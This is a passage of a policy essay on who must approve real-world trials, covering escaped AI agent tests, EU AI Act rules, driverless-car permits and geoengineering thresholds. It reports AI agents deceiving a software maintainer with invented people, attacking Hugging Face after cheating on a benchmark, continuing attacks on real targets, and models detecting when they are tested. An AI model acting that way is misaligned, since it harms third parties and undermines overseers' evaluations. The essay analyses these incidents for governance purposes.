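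The known cases are only some of the total. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Some contacts were closer to a nuisance than a break-in. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* mentions agents that used public wiki pages as message boards and left other people to clean them up. California, which sued OpenAI over its testing in November, alleges at least 80 cyber incidents, though The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claims.

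OpenAI says that neither it nor the wider industry has a standard for reporting misbehaviour during training and testing, SiliconANGLE reports. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst. Prompt notice would let victims repair their systems. It also matters for consent, because people who do not know that a test has reached them cannot object to it, ask for compensation or refuse to take part in the next one.

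### Did the Institute need anyone's consent?

AISI can argue more plausibly than the companies that it did not need consent. It is a public body under an elected government, it had no product to sell, and it was looking for dangers before the public encountered them. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, worked with the software platform GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted, and published its report a week later. It could hardly have asked those users beforehand, since nobody knew whom an agent would contact. The finding was also valuable, as Scientific American reports that AISI called the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

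A public hospital that tests a drug for everyone's benefit still needs its patients' consent, even if nobody is harmed. The software maintainer who dealt with the agent's invented people was taking part in a government test without knowing it. Researchers can sometimes proceed without consent, typically when the risk is minimal and asking for it would make the study impracticable, but an ethics committee normally has to approve the exception first.

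AISI would have struggled to show that it needed such open access. It says it connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and that it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. A connection that allowed downloads but blocked messages and public posts would probably have been enough.

The need for consent therefore depends on what an agent can do with its connection. An agent that only downloads from public sites needs no more permission than any other visitor. If an agent has been told to break into something, has no filters, and can write to anyone, its testers should either limit what it can send or find outsiders willing to be targets. Many companies already have security firms send their staff fake scam emails as a drill. Maintainers of software projects could similarly agree that some contributions they receive over a year may come from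 a test. They would not need to know which ones, so the test could stay realistic.

AISI says it had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An outside reviewer might have asked why the agents needed to post anything. AISI is now arranging an independent review with METR, but the review will cover runs that have already happened. AISI's accountability to the British public also does little for the people its agents contacted, who could have lived anywhere.

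### When a model recognises the test

Testers open connections and add realistic details partly because models are getting better at telling a test from real use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. A language model could learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to, if its training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Its behaviour could change at signs of a test even if the model isn't aware of anything.

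*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models of the time could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model with this ability might pass every laboratory test and still behave badly with customers.

Some of the 2026 incidents involved the opposite mistake. Early in the run in which it published the harmful package, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026. AISI still cannot say whether or when its own agent registered that it was dealing with real people. Lifelike tests make this mistake more likely, because a convincing company is no longer a sign that the target is real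 if testers routinely invent such companies.

Anthropic's three models responded differently to such signs. The oldest, Opus 4.7, continued its attack even after identifying the target as real in its reasoning, while the newest stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Laboratory conditions can also make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating, but they misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test, so in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face and gained nothing. How an agent behaves with a possibly insoluble task, a very large computing budget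 and few safeguards is a poor guide to how the same model would handle a routine job such as a customer's refund.

All this strengthens the case for real-world testing, since some failures will show up only in use, but it strengthens the case for prior rules just as much. Physics and chemistry can show in advance that a trial with a kilogram of chalk will have negligible effects. Laboratory results for an agent can't do this if they can mislead in either direction, so the assurance has to come from limits outside the model, which someone other than the developer could check before the trial starts.

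Outsiders may also be able to check more directly whether models recognise when they are being tested. In November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

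Strict limits could be a sign to the model that it is in a test. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the same limits when it releases the agent more widely, so that the trial and the product look alike. Removing a limit later would then be a new trial.

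## Who must give permission before an AI system is tried in the world?

In the European Union, some developers already need outside approval before they test an AI system on real people. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, mostly exempts research and testing until a developer puts a system on the market or into service, but under Article 2(8) the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The definition sets no minimum size, so even a test on twelve people counts.

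### How the European permit works

Even without the research exemption, a trial needs permission under Article 60 only if the AI system is "high-risk". High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a university place, a loan or asylum.

Suppose a company wants to try a program that ranks job applicants at a few firms in Spain. It must write a plan covering the aims, methods, place, duration and people involved, and send it to Spain's market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless Spanish law requires explicit approval. The company must also register the test in an EU database. It may run the test for up to six months and add six more by notifying the authority and explaining why, without seeking approval again.

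The applicants must give informed consent beforehand. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the program's rankings, and it is liable for any damage under ordinary law. The authority can inspect without warning. It can order changes, suspend the test or end it after a serious incident, or if it has other grounds to think the company is breaking the conditions. It must give its reasons and explain how the company can challenge the decision.

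These rules meet several of van de Poel's conditions about the people exposed that gradual release usually fails to meet. But only participants have the right to consent. An applicant who declines could still lose the job to someone the program ranked highly. The police may also skip consent where asking for it would prevent the test, as long as the test does not harm the people concerned and the police delete those people's data afterwards.

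Approval by silence is the weakest part of the testing rules, because an understaffed authority may miss the deadline without having read the plan. It does protect developers from the open-ended postponement that the SPICE team faced. It also serves one of the lawmakers' aims, speed. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, from the Act's preamble, presents the rules as a way to accelerate development and bring high-risk systems to market. Letting the developer appeal after 30 days, instead of letting it proceed, would prevent endless delay without treating silence as permission.

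### The 2026 changes and an awkward gap

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), extends Article 60 to AI in a range of regulated products, such as medical devices and toys.

A new Article 60a covers cars, aircraft, machinery and some other products. Each country may choose whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products, and a country that does must first write a framework and notify the European Commission. The developer and the authority must agree on a plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. The minimum conditions no longer include registration in the EU database or the ability to reverse the system's decisions. Dropping the reversibility requirement is understandable, because a collision can't be undone, but it removes a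 safeguard from the products most likely to injure someone and leaves more to the quality of each country's framework.

The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone the testing rules, which keep the general starting date of 2 August 2026. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) gave that date when the EU first published the Act.

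Read literally, these rules put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Until December 2027, a company that wants to test its hiring program on a few dozen consenting applicants needs a plan and approval. A competitor could sell a similar program to hundreds of employers without meeting the Act's main high-risk requirements, though data protection and employment law would still apply. If the competitor starts selling before the deadline, its program generally stays exempt from those requirements until the design changes significantly.

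A developer could counter that Article 60 has nothing to apply to yet, because the provisions that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. If that is right, trials would not need a permit for now, which would remove the unfairness. Either way, a rule on trials does little good if a developer can avoid it by deploying without a trial.

### Are general-purpose agents covered?

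Most AI agents are not classed as high-risk, because the classification depends largely on the use the developer intends. An agent that handles refunds for a shop, for example, is not on the list of high-risk uses. If the developer offered the same agent for screening job applicants, a real-world test of that use would need a permit. A developer that connects a general-purpose agent to the internet just to see what it can do would probably not need one, even though such a test is harder to keep within limits than a hiring trial.

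*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing is often unclear, which creates uncertainty and room for misuse. Even in Europe, Article 60 would not have covered the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because they did not involve a high-risk use.

The Act sets separate duties for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and notify the Commission when the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold. None of these duties requires them to wait for approval. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and the 2026 break-ins happened at that stage.

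The Omnibus does change who supervises such systems. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If one of them needed an Article 60 permit, the request would probably go to the AI Office, though the article still names the authority in the country where the test takes place. The AI Office may also set up a regulatory sandbox for these systems. This is a supervised programme in which a developer and a regulator agree on a plan, and it can include real-world tests, unlike the sealed virtual computers that OpenAI used. A developer of agents could volunteer for one but isn't required to.

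### Driverless cars: a permit for each stage

California has more experience than Europe in licensing AI trials, because it has licensed tests of driverless cars since 2014. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company testing with a driver must have $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee, train its drivers and report collisions within ten days. To remove the driver, it also needs a remote link to the car and a plan for dealing with the police and emergency services. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

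Google began testing self-driving cars on Californian roads in 2009, five years before the state issued its first permits, with safety drivers ready to take the wheel. California wrote rules for driverless testing in 2018, after companies had gained years of experience with safety drivers. Long and colleagues proposed a similar approach for climate research, with rules and trials developing together.

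In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars did not count as autonomous because a person had to monitor them. California revoked the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where they needed no special permit and the governor publicly welcomed them.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates such crashes, primarily blamed the driver's inattention. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and Arizona for insufficient oversight. It recommended that the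 state require developers to submit an application explaining how they would manage these risks.

A Californian permit might not have saved her, since California also relied on safety drivers to catch the software's mistakes. It would have helped only if someone had asked how Uber kept its drivers alert and had rejected a bad answer. The case is weaker evidence for permits than it is against relying on a human supervisor without checking how well that person can supervise. An AI agent whose users have to approve its actions could have the same weakness if most of the requests they see are harmless.

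In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that stalled cars were getting in the way of fire engines, but the state had the authority to decide. On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Cruise disputed the department's account of what the company had disclosed, but later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

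The permits gave the state a quick way to take the cars off the road and gave companies a reason to be honest, though they did not prevent the injury. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the state had an option between doing nothing and a complete ban. By contrast, a regulator that has never licensed an AI agent has no permit to suspend, so it would have to find some other legal power, as Alameda's council did with the Hornet's lease.

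Neither pedestrian had agreed to take part in a trial. No city could ask everyone who might cross a road for consent, so the state's approval had to stand in for it. That is easier to defend when most of the people at risk live under the government that gives permission, but an AI agent can reach a computer in a country whose government has never heard of the trial.

### Did international rules for cars come first?

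In one sense, rules for automated driving came before the trials. The road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 require every vehicle to have a driver, though their negotiators were not thinking of software. Early trials with a person at the wheel could comply. Governments later amended the 1968 convention to allow for automated driving.

International rules written for automated cars came after trials had begun. In June 2020, eleven years after Google's first tests, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first binding rule on cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. The rule initially covered only slow motorway traffic. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on draft global rules for fully automated driving and sent them to the forum for a vote due in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed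 by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

The trials gave the negotiators crash records and test methods to work from. Waiting for the UN would have delayed tests with safety drivers by more than a decade, with little obvious benefit to other countries, because a test car endangers only people near it. The example therefore supports national permits before trials more than prior agreement between governments. It is a weaker guide for AI agents, which can cross borders on their own.

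### American states ask for documents

No US state has a comparable permit system for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). California's law on these models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to disclose information, but not to wait for the state's approval. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

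New York came somewhat closer to a rule on release. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. But the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have sued if it disagreed. The governor negotiated a milder version, closer to California's law, without that prohibition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Developers also have to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), but registration does not require the state's approval.

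Disclosure lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its published promises, and a state can fine a company that breaks the law. But a published framework does not protect the owner of a system that an agent later breaks into. SB 53's definition of a reportable loss of control also requires death or bodily injury, so a break-in that injures nobody might not qualify on that ground.

### A safety case before training

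In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case earlier, before starting a frontier training run. This would help with tests that escape containment. Developers increasingly train agents by letting them act through software tools, so an agent could reach the outside world before anyone decides to begin a real-world trial.

After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The safety case amounted to a request for permission, because an operator could not run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, had accepted it. If an AI company writes and approves its own safety case, the exercise may improve its thinking, but nobody outside the company can refuse permission.

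Writing the case would also be harder than it is for an oil platform, because nobody can test a model before it is trained. A developer could estimate its abilities from smaller models, but the stronger part of the case would have to be about containment: which tools the model can use, what it can reach, who is watching, and how quickly they can stop it. An outside engineer could check much of that in advance. The developer could then update the case during training, as the model's abilities become clear, before giving it wider access.

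Requiring permission at the training stage would apply to some models that never reach the public, and would slow research on them. That delay is easier to accept if the requirement covers only a few very large training runs and the reviewer has a deadline. The requirement would not cover an older model that someone later connects to new tools.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested having outside evaluators work inside AI companies as another check. Anthropic committed to accepting them whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this, and OpenAI's November agreement with four outside organisations is a step towards that.

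An evaluator inside the company can see things that a published report may omit, such as a test environment with an open connection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, but it can also order a reactor to shut down. An AI evaluator who finds a problem can warn the company, and perhaps the public if the contract allows it. Unless the contract or a law also lets the evaluator halt a test, the company still decides whether to continue, much as Harvard and ARIA kept the final decision when their committees advised them.

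The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on company controls. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. In 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from several of the same companies, including outside testing before release. The new accord adds more oversight inside each firm. An auditor can check whether a company follows its procedures, but the accord does not require government approval for any trial.

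### Talks between governments

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed on rules for trials. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments used different names for the arrangement. The incident channel would come into use after a test had gone wrong. It could still be valuable if one country's agent broke into the other's systems, because a quick explanation might stop officials from mistaking a failed test for an attack.

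A more relevant treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which governments began signing in September 2024. It generally leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, but it covers testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That could include a test of a general-purpose agent. The convention lets each government decide how to carry out its duties and does not require any national or international body to approve a test beforehand.

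The table sets out who can refuse under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who approves | Before what | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 60 | National authority, or probably the AI Office for some systems | Real-world test of a high-risk system | Yes, but 30 days' silence usually means approval |
| EU, Article 60a | National authority, where a country allows such tests | Real-world test of high-risk AI in cars, aircraft, machinery and similar products | Yes, by not agreeing to the plan |
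| California, driverless cars | Motor vehicle department; utilities commission for passenger services | Each stage of testing, and deployment | Yes, and power to suspend later |
| California and New York, frontier AI | Nobody outside the company | No approval stage | None; penalties for breaking the rules |
| OpenAI's safety-case proposal | Depends on who reviews the case | Frontier training run | Only if the reviewer can reject the case |
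| Evaluators inside companies | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | None, unless a contract or law grants it |
| White House accord | The company | No government approval stage | None |
| US–China dialogue | Nobody | No approval stage | None |

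## What could trigger a requirement for prior agreement, and how wide should it be?

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a trial needs a permit depends mainly on the developer's intended use. A requirement for prior agreement between governments would also need a trigger, which would determine which trials had to wait. The trigger could be a trial's physical size, its purpose, its location and cross-border effects, whether it can spread or be reversed, or the running total of all trials so far. The biodiversity convention's 2010 decision, the closest thing to a worldwide rule for climate trials, combines several of these, and people still disagree about what it covers.

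### The 2010 decision, clause by clause

The disputed sentence is paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33. Its wording, as given in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, breaks down as follows:

- The opening "invites" governments "to consider the guidance below". A government that considers it and then decides otherwise has done what the parties asked.
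- The guidance applies "in the absence of" a global, transparent and effective system of control based on science. No such system exists yet.
- Governments should ensure that no climate-related geoengineering "that may affect biodiversity" takes place. This is the trigger, and it is a low bar, because the effect need be neither certain nor serious.
- The suspension lasts "until there is an adequate scientific basis" and until someone has properly considered the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. Each government judges for itself when that point has come.
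- There is an exception for small scientific studies "in a controlled setting". They must respect Article 3 of the convention, which makes states responsible for preventing damage beyond their borders. They must also be necessary for gathering specific data and undergo a thorough assessment beforehand.

It is unclear what would end the suspension. In a briefing on marine methods, ETC Group (2024) lists a global governance mechanism among the conditions that must be met first. But in the decision's text, the word "until" applies only to the science and the consideration of risks. On a literal reading, a government that found the science adequate could go ahead without any international system, so the decision may not require prior agreement.

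A footnote provisionally defines geoengineering as technologies that deliberately reduce sunlight or increase carbon storage "on a large scale that may affect biodiversity". Taken literally, this would include a very large tree plantation, since the only stated exclusion is for carbon dioxide captured from fossil fuels before it reaches the air. It is also unclear whether "large scale" describes the technology or the particular activity. If it describes the activity, a balloon carrying a kilogram of chalk isn't geoengineering and needs no exception. But the parties wrote an exception for small studies, so they probably thought the decision would otherwise cover small tests of a large-scale technology.

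The words "controlled setting" are the hardest to interpret. In ordinary English they suggest a laboratory or a sealed chamber, like the one in the CLOUDS balloon. Releasing particles into the open stratosphere would not seem to qualify, because the team cannot get them back. However, a study in a sealed room could hardly damage another country's environment, so the reference to Article 3 makes more sense if the parties also had outdoor work in mind.

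Mary Church of the Center for International Environmental Law told Mongabay that even small field experiments could violate the decision, and she wants governments to enforce it at home. Andy Parker now runs the Degrees Initiative, a non-profit that supports research on these methods in developing countries. In the same article, he calls the decision one of the "most misunderstood and misrepresented decisions" in the field and says it stops only work that would have significant adverse effects on biodiversity across borders. Under that interpretation, small trials could go ahead.

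Parker's summary is narrower than the text, because paragraph 8(w) does not require an effect to be significant or to cross a border. Similar words appear in a 2012 decision, in which the parties said that global rules may be "most necessary" for activities with such effects. Church has the better argument about the exception, but a trial needs the exception only if it may affect biodiversity. It is hard to see how a kilogram of chalk dispersed at 20 km would affect any living thing, so Parker is probably right about the smallest balloon flights, though for a different reason. Church is probably right about releasing alkali into open water, because it may affect the life around it and is not done in a controlled setting.

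The decision has no legal force, as Parker also points out, so neither reading binds a government. The United States, where the Harvard and Alameda teams worked and Make Sunsets is based, has never joined the convention. The decision's effect is hard to see even among the convention's parties, who noted in 2016 that very few of them had reported any measures under paragraph 8(w), according to InforMEA's *climate related geoengineering*, a page in a UN database of environmental treaties.

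The parties reaffirmed the decision in 2024. ETC Group (2024) stresses that they also urged governments to ensure its implementation, which is stronger than the original invitation to consider it. In *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, Hassan (2024), who attended the meeting, describes the original decision more mildly, as discouraging large-scale geoengineering.

They do not seem to have changed it in 2026. Fernández Pradel (2025) reports in *CBD* that campaigners asked for stronger language on geoengineering at a preparatory meeting in October 2025, but governments only recalled the earlier decisions in the preamble of their draft. The draft went forward with several passages still in dispute, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–30 October 2025* (2025). None of the decisions from the October 2026 conference that Down To Earth's *Yerevan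 Pathway* mentions concerns geoengineering.

### Two thresholds and a gap

In 2013, Parson and Keith proposed using numbers instead of words such as "small" to set limits on research into methods that reflect sunlight. Parson explains the plan in Legal Planet's *Climate engineering*. Scientists and governments would agree to a moratorium above a forcing of 0.01 W/m². Below 0.000001 W/m², research could go ahead under existing rules and a few extra duties meant partly to discourage researchers from seeking out a lenient country.

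Both figures are averages over the whole Earth and a whole year. The lower one amounts to about 510 megawatts of sunlight in total, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. The upper threshold is 10,000 times higher, but Parson and Keith proposed nothing for the range in between because they doubted that anyone would want to work there soon. They thought research funders and regulators from interested governments could agree on this informally, without a treaty.

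Scaling down from Pinatubo turns the thresholds into tonnes. The 1991 eruption released 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and scientists generally put its peak forcing at 3 to 4 W/m². Taking 3.4 W/m² gives 5 million tonnes for each watt per square metre, so:

- the lower threshold is 5,000,000 × 0.000001 = 5 tonnes a year, and
- the upper threshold is 5,000,000 × 0.01 = 50,000 tonnes a year.

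This assumes, not quite correctly in each case, that half the sulphur has half the effect, that it goes as high as Pinatubo's did, and that the peak forcing lasts a full year. A little sulphur in clean air would probably form smaller droplets than those in Pinatubo's thick haze and reflect more sunlight per tonne, which would lower both figures. But sulphur released at 13 to 16 km would fall out sooner, and Pinatubo's average forcing over a year was below its peak. Both of these would raise the figures.

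The Royal Society's estimate that 1°C of cooling takes 8 to 16 million tonnes a year provides a check on these thresholds. If a forcing of about 1.3 W/m² eventually changes the temperature by 1°C, the estimate implies thresholds of roughly 6 to 12 tonnes and 60,000 to 120,000 tonnes. The two methods agree to within a factor of about two and a half.

The table places the classes of experiment used by POST, and Reflective's proposed experiments, on the Pinatubo scale.

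| Sulphur dioxide in a year | Forcing (W/m²) | Under Parson and Keith's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne (top of POST's small class) | 0.0000002 | Allowed with light duties |
| 5 tonnes | 0.000001 | Lower threshold |
| 10 tonnes (Reflective's first experiment, one flight) | 0.000002 | No proposal |
| 1,000 tonnes (top of POST's intermediate class) | 0.0002 | No proposal |
| 25,000 tonnes (Reflective's second experiment) | 0.005 | No proposal |
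| 50,000 tonnes | 0.01 | Upper threshold |
| 100,000 tonnes (top of Reflective's seasonal range) | 0.02 | Moratorium |

POST's small experiments are all at most a fifth of the lower threshold. Its largest intermediate ones are 200 times that threshold and a fiftieth of the moratorium threshold. In 2013, Parson and Keith reasonably expected that no one would run experiments in this middle range for some time, but Reflective now wants to run both of its main experiments there. Hamilton complained at the time that they gave no support for their claim that only the smallest and largest experiments needed urgent attention, and Reflective's plans strengthen his complaint.

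The 10-tonne flight is also close to the lower threshold. Depending on the method of conversion, it could exceed a limit of 5 tonnes or fall below one of 12. No instrument can detect a millionth of a watt per square metre, so the team would have to use a model, and could choose assumptions that kept the result below the threshold. A limit in tonnes, set separately for each substance and height, would be harder to evade, because an inspector could check the amount by weighing the tank.

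Parson justifies the upper threshold as about the smallest change that a decade or so of climate monitoring could detect, which looks optimistic for temperature. The rough calculation that gave a wait of 1,600 years for 25,000 tonnes also implies that a release would have to be roughly 320,000 tonnes a year, more than six times the threshold, to be detected in ten years of data. The moratorium would therefore begin well before anyone could see the climate respond. A cautious government might like that, but the threshold is then more a political choice than a physical boundary.

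### What size leaves out

A global average can hide a large local effect. The University of Washington plan that Hiar found described spraying over about 10,000 square kilometres of ocean, about 1/51,000 of the Earth's surface. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages about 340 W/m². If ships somehow blocked all the sunlight over that area for a year, the global average forcing would be about 0.007 W/m², still below the moratorium's threshold. People on a nearby coast would reasonably want a different measure, such as the greatest change at any one place.

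Hamilton's objection goes further, because the risks that worry him most are social and political and can't be measured in W/m². The SPICE test supports his objection, since no W/m² threshold would have stopped a spray of plain water. Lin (2016), in *The Missing Pieces of Geoengineering Research Governance*, finds that earlier proposals for governing this research focus on the physical risks of single projects and generally overlook lock-in, moral hazard and the chance that research will contribute to conflict between countries.

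The right response is less clear. If social risk were the trigger, Stardust's private funding would deserve more attention than any balloon flight so far. Governments could regulate commercial interests directly, for example by requiring companies to disclose their funding or by refusing patents. Making harmless trials wait for an agreement would not affect how companies are funded.

### Purpose as a trigger

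A rule based on purpose would apply to SPICE, the Harvard balloon and Make Sunsets, whatever the amount released. It also fits how scientists once behaved. Hamilton recalls that most climate researchers avoided geoengineering research because of how politicians might use it, until the chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006. They thought the purpose of the research mattered even when it was done on a computer.

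A rule that covers only projects with a stated climate purpose rewards concealment, as Parker warned a moratorium would. Two teams could release the same particles from the same aircraft, and only the one that mentioned climate cooling would need approval. A project can also have several purposes, and the sponsors of the Haida project could have avoided such a rule by saying that they only wanted more salmon.

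One partial answer is to base the requirement on the immediate effect a team wants to produce rather than its ultimate motive. The London amendment does this by covering projects that mainly aim to make plankton grow. A similar rule for the atmosphere could cover any deliberate release of reflective particles above a certain height. It would include some ordinary atmospheric research, but teams could no longer avoid the requirement by hiding their motives.

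The incentive to hide a climate purpose also depends on what happens to researchers who declare it. If they only have to fill in a public register, a team gains very little by concealment and could lose its reputation. But if they have to wait for a treaty that may never come, even a careful scientist might prefer to call the work cloud physics. Purpose is therefore a reasonable trigger for disclosure but a poor one for a long suspension.

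Even a disclosure rule needs enforcement. Mongabay describes balloon flights in Britain in 2022 that carried about 400 grams of sulphate, used equipment costing under $1,000, and had no prior notice or government approval. A register would have included these flights only if the organisers had reported them voluntarily or faced a penalty for not reporting them.

Some international texts define the activities they cover by both purpose and size. In 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted wording (also quoted by Mongabay) that activities aimed at "intentional large-scale modification of the atmosphere" should proceed only with prudence and caution. The phrase excludes accidental pollution and probably small trials, but it sets no threshold for "large-scale".

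### Place and effects across borders

A country has an obvious reason to be consulted about a trial that affects it. The parties to the biodiversity convention took this view in 2012, saying that global rules may be most necessary for activities with significant adverse effects across borders, and for those in the atmosphere or beyond national waters. This trigger would cover LOHAFEX, which took place on the high seas, but would let the United States decide on its own about a sprayer on a museum ship in California.

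A rule triggered by effects across borders is hard to apply to stratospheric trials, because wind carries anything released there around the world. If a single particle over a neighbour's territory were enough, every release, including rocket smoke, would need international approval. Limiting the rule to "significant" effects avoids this, but someone must then decide how much is significant, which is again a question of size.

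Simple geographic limits cause other problems, as the coastal limit on iron studies did in 2008. A team can also move its trial elsewhere. Harvard planned its first flight for Sweden, and Uber took its cars from California to Arizona. Parson and Keith tried to discourage such moves with common minimum rules, but Parson concedes that their plan would not compel any government to take part. A country that wanted to attract trials could stay out of the plan and offer a launch site.

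A cross-border trigger would also miss trials that cause serious harm within only one country, such as poisoning its estuary, so national permits would still be necessary.

### Can the trial spread, and can anyone undo it?

A trigger based on spread would cover the release of a hundred mosquitoes carrying a gene drive and exempt the release of a million sterile males. It is the only one of the five triggers that classifies both cases correctly.

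Reversibility works less well as a trigger for climate methods, because it changes with scale. The effects of a small trial fade as the particles fall out of the air, whereas a full programme would be dangerous to stop. A rule based on whether the technology is reversible would block the balloon trial, while one based on whether the trial is reversible would allow it. The second rule is fairer, provided that someone reassesses reversibility before each larger trial.

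Knowledge is never reversible. Nobody can withdraw a published result about the best particle for cooling the planet, just as OpenAI could not take back the method its agent had posted in a public contest. If this kind of irreversibility triggered a requirement for prior agreement, the requirement would cover all research, both indoor and outdoor.

Developers could evade the rule by claiming without proof that a design will die out, so the burden of proof should fall on them. A team with a supposedly self-limiting gene drive would need the same permission as a team whose drive could spread, until caged tests and outside reviewers gave good reason to think its drive could not. This would delay some safe trials, and the delay would be most worthwhile where nobody could recall the organisms.

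### The running total

Hamilton's point about many small projects suggests counting trials together. A company might divide a 40-tonne release into ten flights of 4 tonnes, each below Parson and Keith's lower threshold. Their yearly average offers some protection if regulators add up all the flights in a project, but none if ten companies each fly once.

The releases are unlikely to add up to a physical problem soon, because it would take 10,000 of them at the lower threshold within a year to reach the upper one. The political effects that worry Hamilton could build up much faster.

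This trigger depends on a register, because a regulator can't add up trials it doesn't know about. Andrea Hinwood, the UN Environment Programme's chief scientist, told Mongabay that it would be great to have a record of "who's doing what" and of the results. Even with a complete record, a fixed cap would raise the difficult question of who could use the remaining allowance. A cap is meant to limit trials, but it might lead teams to rush to fly before others used up the allowance.

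Lin proposes an assessment of the whole field that continues as research develops and covers lock-in, moral hazard and conflict as well as physical hazards. Policy-makers could use the results to decide which safeguards to add. The trigger could be a date, a certain number of trials, or a proposal for a release ten times larger than any before it, and it need not be exact. A field-wide assessment answers Hamilton better than a stricter limit on each experiment, though it can't prevent the first trial from creating momentum.

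| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical size | Large releases | Symbolic trials, concentrated local effects, organisms that multiply | Choose favourable model assumptions or split the release |
| Purpose | Trials of any size meant to inform deployment | The same release made for another reason | Describe the work differently |
| Place and cross-border effect | Harm to other countries, work on the high seas | Serious harm at home | Move to a willing country |
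| Spread and reversal | Gene drives, self-copying software | Large effects that fade, political momentum | Claim without proof that the release will die out |
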